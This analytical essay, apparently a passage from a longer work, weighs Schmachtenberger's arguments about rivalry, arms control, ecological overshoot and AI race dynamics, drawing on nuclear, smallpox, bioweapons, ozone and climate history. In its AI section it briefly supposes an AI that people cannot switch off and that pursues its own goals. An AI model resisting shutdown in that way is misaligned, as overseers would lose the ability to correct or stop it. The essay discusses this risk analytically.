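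Either side could quickly expand its deployed nuclear forces. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that crews could load nuclear weapons onto American bombers within days or weeks, and that adding warheads to submarines would take many months. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed forces would nearly double.

The world's usable nuclear stockpiles rose from 9,614 warheads to 9,745 during 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). Russia accounts for 91 of the additional 131, though part of its increase comes from better information rather than new weapons. The total including retired warheads fell by 54, which Kristensen and Korda attribute entirely to Russia and the United States dismantling retired warheads (*World nuclear forces*, 2026). All nine nuclear states are modernizing their arsenals. China has about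 620 warheads and is adding to them faster than any other country, and President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's arsenal in March (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). For now, mismanagement restrains the United States and Russia almost as much as diplomacy does. The new American land-based missile is at least four years late and about 81 percent over budget, and Russia's new heavy missile is more than eight years late.

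On November 19, 2026, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports, announced no talks on arms control. Two days later Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggested they discuss a promise by each country to keep no more than 700 launchers. All three already have fewer, so none would have to give anything up, and launchers can be counted by satellite, without inspectors.

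The proposal is modest because satellites cannot easily show how many warheads a missile carries. About 200 American land-based missiles carry one warhead each but could carry three, so the United States could add 400 warheads without adding launchers. Lewis accepts that the cap would not stop China from catching up in warheads, and hopes mainly to gain time for talks.

Arms control has shown that enemies can limit a weapon they both want, but it has done much less to make them safe. The number of warheads has fallen by 83 percent, but the danger has fallen by far less, because a war fought with only the roughly 2,100 warheads now on high alert would still be a catastrophe.

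### Smallpox, and the germs the Soviet Union kept

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the world eradicate smallpox. The disease was still killing around two million people a year when the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign in 1967 under an American doctor, Donald Henderson. The Soviet Union gave well over a billion doses of vaccine, and American specialists ran much of the work in West Africa. Health workers isolated each patient, vaccinated everyone nearby and paid rewards for reports of new cases. They kept searching for at least two years after a country's last known case, and an international commission then visited to confirm that the disease was gone. The last natural infection was in Somalia in 1977, and the whole campaign cost about $300 million.

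The superpowers cooperated to eradicate smallpox at the height of the Cold War, but neither had anything to gain from the disease persisting in Somalia. The United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to protect its own people, and could stop once the virus was gone. The hard part was reaching every village, since one infected country could reinfect the rest. Schmachtenberger has never denied that rivals cooperate when both benefit.

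The same two governments also bargained over biological weapons. President Richard Nixon renounced American ones in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons already deterred attack and poorer enemies might copy a weapon that was cheap to make. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, but it has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

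The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly enlarged its weapons programme, hiding much of it in a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat. At its peak the programme employed tens of thousands of people. After the 1979 anthrax release at Sverdlovsk, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and for years many Western scientists, including the American biologist Matthew Meselson, found that believable. When Meselson's team was able to visit in 1992, it found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military compound on the day of the release. Sheep and cows had died further along the same line. Outsiders had needed 13 years to prove the breach, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme that same year, 1992.

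Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat before he moved to the United States, later said that it had produced tons of smallpox as a weapon. If so, the success of the vaccination campaign made the weapon more dangerous, because countries had stopped vaccinating and fewer people were immune each year. Schmachtenberger warns about this kind of effect.

The United States gave up germ weapons while the Soviet Union built more of them than any country before or since, yet the United States came out ahead. This outcome goes against Schmachtenberger's history of the plough, in which people who refuse a powerful technology lose to those who adopt it. The United States could give up the weapons because it had another way to deter an attack. Soviet leaders seem to have doubted that the renunciation was genuine, and without inspections they had no good way to find out, so even an honest promise did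 little to reassure them.

### Communities that look after what they share

States struggle to trust one another, but smaller groups have managed shared resources for centuries. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, collected their methods in *Governing the Commons* (1990). Many economists had assumed that people would ruin a shared pasture or fishery unless a government controlled it or somebody owned it, but she found communities that had preserved theirs without either arrangement.

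About a hundred fishers in the Turkish port of Alanya used to fight over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they listed the places and began drawing lots for them every September. Each day, every boat moved one place to the east, and from January they moved back to the west, so everyone got the same number of days at the good spots. The arrangement needed little policing, because anyone who took a good spot out of turn would meet the fisher whose turn it was, who had a strong reason to object.

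Ostrom also studied failures, including other Turkish fisheries where users never agreed on rules. She compared them with the successes and identified eight principles that lasting arrangements tended to share. The table compares these principles with relations between states.

| Principle | In a fishing village | Between states |
|---|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and on who may use it | Only local boats may fish the bay | No country can shut another out of the atmosphere |
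| Rules that suit local conditions and share costs fairly | Boats take turns at the best spots | Governments dispute whether past emissions should count |
| Users help to make the rules | Fishers meet and decide | Governments negotiate, and any of them can refuse to join |
| Monitors who answer to the users | Fishers watch one another | Satellites and air samples catch some cheating, but not secret laboratories |
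| Penalties that start small and grow | A warning, then a fine | Trade penalties work on some states but hardly on the strongest |
| Cheap, quick ways to settle disputes | An argument in the coffee house | Courts are slow, and powerful states can ignore them |
| Outside authorities let users organize | The national government accepts the local rules | No higher authority exists to interfere or to help |
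| Layers of organization for larger systems | Villages coordinate along a coast | Cities, countries and groups of countries each act at their own level |

A later review of 91 studies by Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás (2010) found that the evidence supported the principles fairly well. Ostrom and four colleagues had discussed the difficulties of applying them to the whole planet in a 1999 article in *Science*. A global agreement has far more parties, with less in common, and the problems change faster than people can learn about them. Global treaties also need the consent of every country they bind, so a reluctant country can demand favours for joining. There is only one planet, so nobody can try out rules and start again elsewhere if they fail.

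In a 2009 paper on climate change for the World Bank, Ostrom argued that cities, regions and countries should act without waiting for a global treaty, since many of them would get cleaner air or lower fuel bills. Sceptics answer that if one city burns less coal, the price of coal falls slightly and somebody else burns more. They can also point out that the fishers of Alanya live beside the people they might cheat, while most heads of government leave office within a decade.

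Schmachtenberger is closer to Ostrom than his argument with Rutt might suggest. In the 2022 conversation on The Great Simplification, he says the world needs effective global governance but not a world government, and that a decentralized process might provide it. But he thinks more has to change first than it did in Ostrom's fishing villages, where people kept their own boats and went on competing to sell their fish.

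### Whether energy is different in kind

In that conversation Schmachtenberger himself brings up successes, among them the ozone agreement, seat belts and the campaign against smoking. He accepts that concerned people beat a profitable industry in each case. But he calls these victories "different in kind" from what is needed now, because each rule affected a single industry, while every business and army needs energy. He cites the history of the Kyoto climate treaty as an example of the resistance.

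Hagens suggests that a country that gave up cheap oil early might be better off than its neighbours in 20 to 40 years. Schmachtenberger replies that its rivals would gain an advantage and use it before the country's investment paid off. He also argues that no one can compel a large state to join in, because punishing a nuclear power or a vital trading partner might do more damage than the emissions would.

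The climate record up to about 2012 supports Schmachtenberger. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required rich countries to cut their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Canada pulled out in 2011. The remaining countries met their targets as a group, partly because Soviet-era industry had collapsed, but worldwide emissions from fossil fuels rose by about half between 1990 and 2012.

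The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country choose its own target and has no penalties. The United States has left it twice, most recently in January 2026. The UN Environment Programme projected 3 to 3.5°C of warming by 2100 when countries adopted the agreement, and about 2.8°C under 2025 policies, a small improvement for ten years' work.

Clean energy has changed the problem more than the treaties have. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from large new solar plants cost about 90 percent less in 2024 than in 2010. Battery prices have fallen almost as fast. In 2024 Pakistan imported enough solar panels to equal more than a third of its power system's total capacity. Households and factories bought them because they were tired of expensive, unreliable grid electricity, not because a treaty required it.

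The earlier model shows why price matters. A racer gained 3 and did itself a harm of 1, so it raced. Suppose a clean alternative now offers a gain of 2.5 and does no harm. Racing brings only 0.5 more than the alternative and still does the racer a harm of 1, so it switches, even if all its rivals keep racing. When the harm spreads over the whole world, a small country's own share is close to zero, so the alternative has to be about as cheap as the original before switching is in the country's interest. Solar power now often is in sunny countries, but clean alternatives for long-distance aircraft and blast furnaces are not.

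Climate change is mainly a by-product of burning coal, oil and gas, but in his reply Schmachtenberger describes it as a by-product of using energy itself. Factories need a source of energy, just as refrigerators need a coolant, but neither needs a harmful one. A state's power also no longer depends only on fossil fuels. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, partly to sell and partly because an enemy navy could cut off its oil. Rivalry between states has made these products cheaper, although the tariffs that rivals put on one another's panels push the price back up.

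He is still right that energy is much harder. CFCs brought in about 2 percent of DuPont's revenue, while fossil fuels still supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. Emissions from burning them reached a record of about 38 billion tonnes in 2025. So far clean energy has mostly met new demand without cutting total emissions. Whether it can cut them depends on economic growth as much as on rivalry.

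### What the successes had in common

| Case | Few actors | Cheap substitute | Visible cheating | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | A few producers at first, later many countries | Yes, within several years | Yes | Use down about 99 percent |
| Nuclear warheads | Two states with nearly all of them | A smaller arsenal deters almost as well | Mostly | Down 83 percent since 1986, usable ones now rising |
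| Smallpox | No | Nothing to give up | Yes | No natural cases since 1977 |
| Germ weapons | Yes | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | No | A huge secret programme after the ban |
| Climate | No, though a few countries emit most | Only recently, and not for everything | Mostly | Emissions up about two-thirds since 1990 |

Shared danger isn't in the table because all five cases had it. It may be necessary, since rivals have little reason to agree without it, but it clearly isn't enough. Having few actors makes negotiation easier, yet the campaign against smallpox succeeded with nearly every country in the world, and the germ weapons ban failed with two main parties. The clearest difference between the cases is how much outsiders could detect. Rivals kept reasonably well to limits on things that a satellite, an air sample or a village health worker could detect, and the worst breach took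 place in laboratories that outsiders couldn't enter. Treaties to limit engineered viruses or AI could face the same problem.

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as the conditions affect one another. Many uses of CFCs had no good substitutes in 1987, and chemical companies developed them once the protocol guaranteed buyers. Solar panels became cheap partly because Germany paid people to install them when they were expensive, which gave Chinese factories a reason to expand. Governments can therefore create some of these conditions, and they have done so while remaining rivals. This counts against Schmachtenberger's claim that regulation is formally impossible, though not against his view that it often fails.

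Another weakness of the history is that everyone who studies it lives in a world that survived. This hardly affects the evidence on ozone, because plenty of people would have been left to measure the damage if the protocol had failed. It affects the evidence on nuclear weapons a good deal. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe since the first Soviet test in 1949 has been 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The chance of getting through those 77 years is 93 percent at the lower risk and 46 percent at the higher, so survival should move that person from even odds to about two to one in favour of the lower risk. But if a catastrophe would have left no one to study the risk, anyone who studies it will find that humanity survived, however small the chance was. Some philosophers argue that survival is then no evidence about the size of the risk, and others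 disagree. Since a nuclear war would probably have left some people alive to study it, the right odds are likely to lie between even and two to one.

Near misses provide partial evidence of how well rivals have restrained dangerous technology. They leave records even when no disaster follows, and counts of warheads or treaties don't capture them. In October 1962, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine near Cuba to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a shipmate's later account, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped talk him out of it.

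## Whether growth is outrunning the planet's limits

Ecological damage builds up over decades and rarely produces a near miss like the one off Cuba. People can measure much of it as it happens. Discussions of growth often merge three claims: that it is damaging the planet, that it must end in collapse, and that a collapse would be existential. Each claim needs its own evidence. Similarly, a family that spends more than it earns is running down its savings, but it may find better-paid work before the money is gone, and people can survive bankruptcy if it does not.

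### Seven boundaries out of nine

The best-known measure of the damage is a set of nine planetary boundaries, one for each of the processes that keep the Earth stable. For most of them, scientists pick one or two measurable quantities, such as the carbon dioxide in the air, and mark the level where the risk of serious disruption starts to rise and the level where it becomes high. The baseline is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady climate in which people developed farming and cities.

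Caesar, Rockström and colleagues (2026), in *Planetary Health Check 2026*, judge that humanity has crossed seven of the nine planetary boundaries. According to Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, climate change, the loss of living nature, fertilizer use and synthetic chemicals are in the high-risk zone, while land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. A press release that Muser Press reprinted in *2026 report finds seven planetary boundaries beyond safe limits* (2026) says that all seven are at their worst recorded levels and that only ozone and airborne particles have improved over the past decade.

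The table gives some of the values from *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025), the previous edition of the assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK).

| Quantity | Boundary | High-risk line | 2025 value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide in the air (parts per million) | 350 | 450 | 423 |
| Extinctions per million species per year | 10 | 100 | 100–1,000 |
| Original forest still standing (lower is worse) | 75% | 54% | 59% |
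| Nitrogen fixed for farming (million tonnes a year) | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Land with disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Ozone (Dobson units, lower is worse) | 277 | 263 | 286 |

Crossing a boundary is different from passing a tipping point, where a small change sets off a large shift that is hard to reverse. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, said in Smithsonian Magazine's *Humans Have Exceeded Six of the Nine Boundaries Keeping Earth Habitable* that crossing six boundaries "isn't a guarantee of disaster". For example, scientists judged nitrogen to be over the limit in 2009, and world harvests have grown since. Meanwhile, nitrogen runoff has left large areas of coastal sea with too little oxygen for fish.

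The number of crossed boundaries is also a poor measure of how fast things are getting worse. It has risen from three in 2009 to seven, partly because scientists have learned to measure more of the nine. Ocean acidification joined the list in 2025, only slightly past its boundary, after PIK had revised that boundary using better estimates of the preindustrial ocean. The boundary for synthetic chemicals is zero releases without adequate safety testing, so almost any industrial society would cross it.

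The claim that the economy is damaging the planet is about as well supported as a claim of this kind can be. But the amount of damage per unit of growth can change. The ozone layer, for example, has started to recover while the world economy has nearly tripled.

### The model that predicted a collapse

The claim that growth must end in collapse draws heavily on *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book that the Club of Rome commissioned from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their computer model, World3, links population, capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. In the standard run, industry uses up the best ores and fuels first, and extracting the rest takes more and more machinery. This leaves less to invest in farms, clinics and new factories, so industrial output falls, then food production, then population. Critics objected that the world had more resources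 than the model assumed. *Ecological limits* recounts that when the researchers doubled the amount, the simulation still ended in collapse, this time from pollution.

The economist Robert Solow replied that scarcity raises prices, which gives people a reason to find substitutes. This works quite well for copper, which somebody owns and sells, but badly for the atmosphere, because nobody charges for emitting carbon dioxide unless a government steps in. Solow's objection is therefore stronger against the run in which resources give out than against the one in which pollution causes the collapse.

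In *Update to limits to growth*, Herrington (2021) compared real figures for ten variables, such as birth rates and food per person, with four runs of a later version of the model. For each variable, Herrington noted which run came closest in both level and recent rate of change, and counted a tie for each run involved.

| Run | Times it fitted best | What happens later in the run |
|---|---|---|
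| Exceptionally fast technical progress | 7 | Moderate decline |
| Double the resources | 6 | Collapse from pollution |
| Standard | 4 | Collapse from depletion |
| Fast progress and a decision to limit output | 3 | No collapse, and welfare stays high |

In the two runs that fitted best, growth stops within about a decade of the study, but only one of them goes on to collapse. The two runs barely differ before 2020, so the data could hardly be used to choose between them. Nor could the resource figures be used to distinguish the standard run from the one with double the resources, because Herrington measured the fraction remaining, and the model gives the same curve for both.

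Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's settings to match eight series of data, most of them covering 50 years. This reduced the overall error by 18 percent. In the adjusted model, collapse comes between 2024 and 2030 because resources run out. With so many settings to vary, some of the improvement may come from overfitting. One of the new settings implies more workers than there are people of working age.

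Nebel and colleagues thought the downturn might already be visible, because the United Nations' index of human development had begun to fall in 2019. Most of that fall came from Covid-19, and the index was back at a record level by 2023. World industrial output was still growing in 2025. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on the model's timing of the peak, and say its equations hold only while output is rising, since people would reorganize their economies in a collapse. *A New Calculation of Global Trends* (Warm, 2026), a guest post on a blog, uses motor vehicles to represent the whole industrial system. It projects that industry is peaking now and that population will fall from about 2030, but car sales are a narrow basis for such a broad forecast.

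A good match with the past can't confirm a turn that hasn't happened. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to some two thousand years of population estimates. Their formula was

*N* = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. As *t* approaches 2026.87, *N* grows without limit, which is why, as *1960 Science paper predicted human population doomsday on Nov 13, 2026* (2026) recalls, the forecast had an exact date. Forty years after publication the formula was only about 12 percent too high. By 2020 it was more than three times too high, and the world's population in 2026 is only about 8.3 billion. World3 has a better account of causes than von Foerster's curve had, but its most important prediction is also about the part of the graph that nobody has seen yet.

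### Growth with less damage

Collapse is avoidable if economies can grow while doing less harm. Economists call this decoupling. Decoupling is relative if the harm grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if the harm falls while the economy grows.

Relative decoupling is common. The world economy is roughly 2.7 times as large as it was in 1990, while carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by about two-thirds. Absolute decoupling has happened in some rich countries. Britain's greenhouse gas emissions have halved since 1990 while its economy has grown by about 80 percent. Schmachtenberger objects that rich countries move their dirty production abroad. That explains part of the drop in Britain's emissions, but they have also fallen by more than a quarter since 2007 even counting those from imports.

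In 2023 Jefim Vogel and Jason Hickel looked for absolute decoupling in 36 high-income countries, counting emissions from imports. They found it in 11 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Canada. At the rates these countries achieved between 2013 and 2019, they would need more than 220 years on average to cut their emissions by 95 percent. Vogel and Hickel judged these rates against a very demanding standard, an equal share per person of the emissions that would keep warming to 1.5°C. Missing that target would cause a lot of harm, but it wouldn't by itself mean collapse.

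Suppose the world economy grows by 3 percent a year and the goal is to cut emissions by 5 percent a year. Emissions per dollar must then fall by 7.8 percent a year, because 1.03 × 0.922 is about 0.95. Since 1990 they have fallen by about 1.5 percent a year. Ending growth would lower the required rate to 5 percent, which would close less than half of the gap between 7.8 and 1.5 percent. Most of the reduction would still have to come from replacing coal, oil and gas.

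The record on materials is worse. The UN's International Resource Panel estimates that people extracted about 31 billion tonnes of sand, ore, crops, fuel and other materials in 1970, and about 107 billion in 2024. Since 2000, extraction has grown nearly as fast as the world economy. Total tonnage is a crude measure of harm, because a tonne of gravel does much less harm than a tonne of coal.

### How much of an efficiency gain survives

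Hagens's figures from 2023, 36 percent more efficiency and 63 percent more energy use since 1990, are close to the official ones. They fit much better if the efficiency figure means that the energy used per dollar of output fell by 36 percent. The economy would then be 1.63 ÷ 0.64, or about 2.5, times its 1990 size, which was roughly true by 2020. If each unit of energy instead produced 36 percent more output, the economy would be only 2.2 times its 1990 size, which is too small. Energy use has continued to rise, and by 2024 it was more than 70 percent above the 1990 level.

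On this reading, producing the same output at 1990 efficiency would have taken about 155 percent more energy than in 1990, instead of the actual 63 percent more. But energy per dollar also falls when people spend more on haircuts and less on steel, so better machines account for only some of the change.

In 2021, Paul Brockway and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of whole economies and concluded that the rebound may wipe out more than half of the expected saving. The same year, Stephan Bruns, Alessio Moneta and David Stern estimated that the rebound in the United States reaches about 100 percent within four years, which leaves no saving. The rebound is hard to estimate because efficiency, prices and growth all change together. These estimates still suggest that Schmachtenberger and Hagens are closer to the truth about whole economies than the examples of cars and refrigerators imply.

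The rebound is in energy use, however, and the damage depends on where the energy comes from. If a factory saves electricity and then uses the savings to run more machines on solar power, its energy use rises again but its emissions barely increase.

### Will there be ever more people?

Population growth was faster than exponential for a long time, and now it is slower. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) compares different periods using curves of the form

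*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × exp[(*t*/*τ*)^*β*]

where *N*₀ is the population at the start, *t* is the time since then and *τ* sets the pace. If *β* is 1, this is ordinary exponential growth. The best fit for 1929 to 1978 has a *β* of 1.52, so the growth rate itself was increasing. For 1970 to 2023, *β* is 0.85.

In its 2024 projections, the United Nations expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then fall slightly. A 2020 forecast from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation puts the peak at 9.7 billion in 2064. Both forecasts could be wrong, but in both, growth ends because people have fewer children. In World3's standard run, the population peaks much sooner, because of hunger and rising death rates.

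The economy can keep growing after the population peaks. If the population stays level and income per person rises by 2 percent a year, the economy will grow about sevenfold in a century. The population peak may also be too high. *Earth's Population Has Surpassed The Planet's Capacity, Study Suggests* (Cockerill, 2026) reports on research which found that there are already more people than the Earth can sustainably support at current consumption.

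*50 years after the Limits to Growth report*, a summary by the Catalan research institution ICREA, describes a review that finds growing evidence that endless growth is incompatible with the planet's wellbeing. But the review also cites data suggesting that everyone could live decently on a fraction of today's output and materials. There is no single limit on population, because the number of people the planet can support depends on what they use.

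### What happened on Easter Island

Schmachtenberger supports his argument with civilizations that destroyed themselves. The most famous such case is Easter Island, or Rapa Nui. In *Collapse* (2005), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that the islanders cut down their forest, partly to move their giant statues, and that famine and war then killed most of a population of perhaps 15,000 before Europeans arrived in 1722.

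The forest did disappear, but the archaeologists Terry Hunt and Carl Lipo doubt most of the rest. They think that rats brought by the settlers did much of the damage by eating palm nuts, that the population never rose much above 3,000, and that the islanders fed themselves from gardens where stones covering the soil kept it moist.

In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues used DNA from 15 Easter Islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950 to test whether the island's population collapsed in the 1600s. When a population shrinks to a small fraction of its size, its descendants inherit much less genetic variety. The team found no sign of such a loss. The genomes fit a small population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru took about a third of the islanders and smallpox killed many of those who remained. By 1877 only about 110 people were left.

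A modest or short-lived fall in population might not show up in fifteen genomes, but they are strong evidence against the disaster Diamond described. The islanders badly damaged their land and adapted to the damage. Outsiders who wanted their labour caused the eventual catastrophe, which fits Schmachtenberger's argument about rivalry much better than his argument about depletion.

Some other cases are less doubtful. Long droughts almost certainly contributed to the fall of Maya cities, for example. *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018) offers a possible explanation of why decline is so often quicker than growth. It turns Joseph Tainter's account into a simulation in which bureaucracy first helps production and later burdens it. In most runs, the decline is faster than the growth before it. The result varies with the starting assumptions, though, and it is harder to show that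 a particular society fell this way than that one could.

### Whether people would recover

A collapse is existential only if it kills everyone or if the survivors never rebuild. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* uses planetary boundaries to think about existential risk, on the grounds that crossing them could have irreversible consequences for human survival. But the boundaries mark departures from Holocene conditions, and humans lived through some 300,000 years of other conditions, including ice ages. Those people numbered a few million at most and did not farm. Leaving Holocene conditions therefore threatens eight billion people who depend on harvests much more than it threatens the survival of the species.

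Past disasters suggest that societies can absorb enormous losses. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's people in about five years, and the survivors kept their towns, laws and universities. A global collapse could be harder to recover from, because people have already used up most of the easily reached coal and oil. Survivors would also have some advantages, including libraries and the refined metal in cities.

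*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) simulates several imagined futures, each 200 times over 1,000 years. In "Big Brother", civilization collapses nearly ten times on average and keeps starting again, while in "Golden Age" it never collapses. The simulation's rules allow for recovery, so it illustrates what repeated collapse might look like but doesn't show that real people would recover.

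Ord put the existential risk from environmental damage other than climate change at 1 in 1,000 over a century, the same as for climate change. Such damage is more likely to cause a permanent disaster indirectly, through war. Countries short of water or food may fight over them, and some of those countries have nuclear weapons. Growth would then matter mainly because it gives rivals more to fight about.

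### Would a world without rivals still overshoot?

In the 2023 conversation with Hagens, Schmachtenberger traced growth to narrow goals, and one of his examples involves no competitor. An international agency has the job of ending hunger, and its budget depends on how many people it feeds. It promotes fertilizer and pesticides, which help feed people but also kill pollinators and create dead zones in the sea. Everyone involved may mean well, but if the staff gave equal weight to the pollinators, they would miss their targets and lose their funding.

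Ordinary wants can push nitrogen use past the planetary boundary, even in a peaceful world. Synthetic fertilizer feeds about half of the world's people, and farmers would have to cut nitrogen use by more than 60 percent to return to the boundary. They could waste much less nitrogen, and people could eat less meat, but a world of eight billion people who liked meat would still be well over the boundary.

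In 1973, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even a sole owner who faces no threat from anyone else can have a reason to destroy a resource. Suppose one company owns all the whales in an ocean. They are worth $100 million, and their numbers grow by 4 percent a year, so the company can earn $4 million a year forever by catching only the increase. If it kills them all and invests the money at 7 percent, it earns $7 million a year. This assumes that the price of whales holds up and that the last ones are as easy to catch as the first. Schmachtenberger could reply that competition between investors helps set the 7 percent, but an owner who cared much more about this year than about the distant future would make the same choice without that competition.

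Debt can have a similar effect. A united world would still owe pensions and repayments that earlier governments and companies had promised on the assumption of growth, and voters would still want them paid.

Rivalry pushes growth further. When Japan's leaders set out to industrialize in the late nineteenth century, their slogan was "rich country, strong army", because they had seen what European gunboats had done to China. Stalin justified his five-year plans in much the same way. If states did not fear one another, some would probably choose to grow more slowly.

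However, rivals do not always grow. The clans of Tikopia, a Pacific island of less than two square miles, sometimes fought, yet the islanders kept their population roughly steady for centuries, partly by harsh means such as infanticide. In about 1600 they killed all their pigs, which were eating too much of the food. South Korea faces a nuclear-armed enemy across its border and needs conscripts. Its governments have spent heavily to encourage births, yet in 2024 its fertility rate was about 0.75 children per woman, one of the lowest ever recorded in any country.

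## Does AI speed up all three?

Schmachtenberger thinks AI speeds up the depletion of the planet, the races between rivals and the spread of destructive power, all at once.

### AI as an accelerant

Schmachtenberger set out the idea in a conversation with Hagens dated May 17, 2023, in organism.earth's *Artificial Intelligence and the Superorganism* (2023). On The Great Simplification, he separates two dangers. One is an AI that people can't switch off and that pursues its own goals, perhaps using up everything else on Earth to reach them. He takes this very seriously but counts it as one risk among many, like engineered pandemics. The other is ordinary use. When every army, government and company uses AI for what it already wanted to do, AI becomes "an accelerant" to all the other risks.

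One reason is that AI improves other tools. A computer, unlike a nuclear weapon, can help people design drones, edit genes, produce propaganda, trade and design better computers. Military planners call a technology dual-use if it has both civilian and military applications, and Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use".

AI also serves the aims of whoever uses it. A perfectly obedient AI could help a mining company dig up a forest or help a general plan an attack. Making AI obedient would therefore not remove this danger, and might add to it.

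Schmachtenberger illustrates AI's power with a Google program that, he says, played itself at chess a trillion times in three hours and then beat the best earlier program by roughly 38 to 0, with some ties. In the match that Google published in 2017, its program AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 after training for nine hours on about 44 million games. That was still an astonishing result. He then argues that chess, Go and StarCraft are games of military strategy, so AI could dominate real wars in the same way. This is less convincing, because a program can't practise on a perfect copy of a war as it can with chess.

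AI also speeds up good work, as Schmachtenberger acknowledges. He says that if he had a daughter dying of cancer, he would think it cruel to slow down a system that might save her. As an accelerant, AI makes things worse only if they were already getting worse, or if it helps harmful uses more than good ones. Suppose harm grows by 5 percent a year and people's capacity to prevent or repair it grows by 3 percent. After 50 years, harm has gained on repair by a factor of about 2.6. If AI doubles both rates, the factor is about 6.4. If repair was already growing faster than harm, AI would widen that lead instead. Schmachtenberger believes that the world was already getting worse and that AI helps harmful uses more, because he thinks competition rewards people who ignore risks.

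His final, much stronger claim is that companies and states already act like a superintelligence made of people, and that no group whose goal is narrower than "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" can safely build a general AI. This standard rules out every company and government, and probably most charities, and nobody could test whether a group had met it. His milder point, that a company required to maximize profit will build AI that serves profit, is hard to dispute.

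### The case for getting there first

Schmachtenberger returned to the subject on The Great Simplification (2024), where he described an argument he hears from people who run AI companies. They say AGI is coming whatever anyone does, because nobody can stop everybody from building it. Whoever builds it first may be able to control it, and would then run the world. If nobody can control it, coming second is no safer than coming first. So, they argue, anyone who cares about anything should try to win and accept whatever harm that involves.

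He calls this the most extreme case of motivated reasoning he has ever seen. He says everyone who makes the argument concludes that they should win, rather than deciding that a competitor is better qualified and going to help.

The argument also treats the danger as fixed. Suppose four companies are racing and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percent. A fifth company joins, everyone hurries a little more, and the chance rises to 22 percent. If the newcomer has a one in five chance of winning, joining improves the expected future only if a world it led would be about 13 percent better than one led by a rival. Its founders may well believe that, but if each of the other four companies believes the same about itself, most of them must be wrong.

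The history of the leading AI companies fits Schmachtenberger's description. He repeats a joke from the field that the fastest way to increase AI risk is to found an AI safety organization. OpenAI began as a nonprofit partly out of concern about Google's DeepMind. Some OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted more attention to safety, and Anthropic then took $300 million from Google and joined the race. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, later left to start a company that aims directly at superintelligence.

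Better evidence comes from companies' own rules, where competition, and not just enthusiasm for the technology, has loosened restraints. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax some of its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Two months earlier, Google had dropped a promise not to build AI for weapons, and its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

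### The race in 2026

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *Yes They Want to Kill Us* (Solnit, 2026) quotes his message that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". One departing employee is limited evidence about a whole industry, but the spending is consistent with his description. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, 2026) reports the future commitments of five companies, though some of those commitments are unrelated to AI.

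Spending alone doesn't prove there is a race, since a company without competitors might also build data centres if it expected customers to pay for them. But the spending makes a race harder to stop. Some of the commitments are leases of up to 30 years, and a company that has signed one needs growing revenue even if it no longer thinks speed is wise. Pensions and loans similarly make it painful for a country to stop growing.

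AI may also speed up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that all its authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. In September 2025, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that his median forecast for AGI was 2029 and that competition between the United States and China was bringing the date closer.

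If these forecasts are right, they challenge Schmachtenberger's original argument that no lead lasts because rivals copy one another. A company whose AI doubled the speed of its research would do two years' work in one, adding a year to its lead over any rival without such an AI. A small lead could then become permanent. This may never happen, because rivals only a few months behind would soon get the same boost. But the possibility gives everyone a stronger reason to hurry, which supports the part of his theory most relevant here, that competition pushes rivals to move faster.

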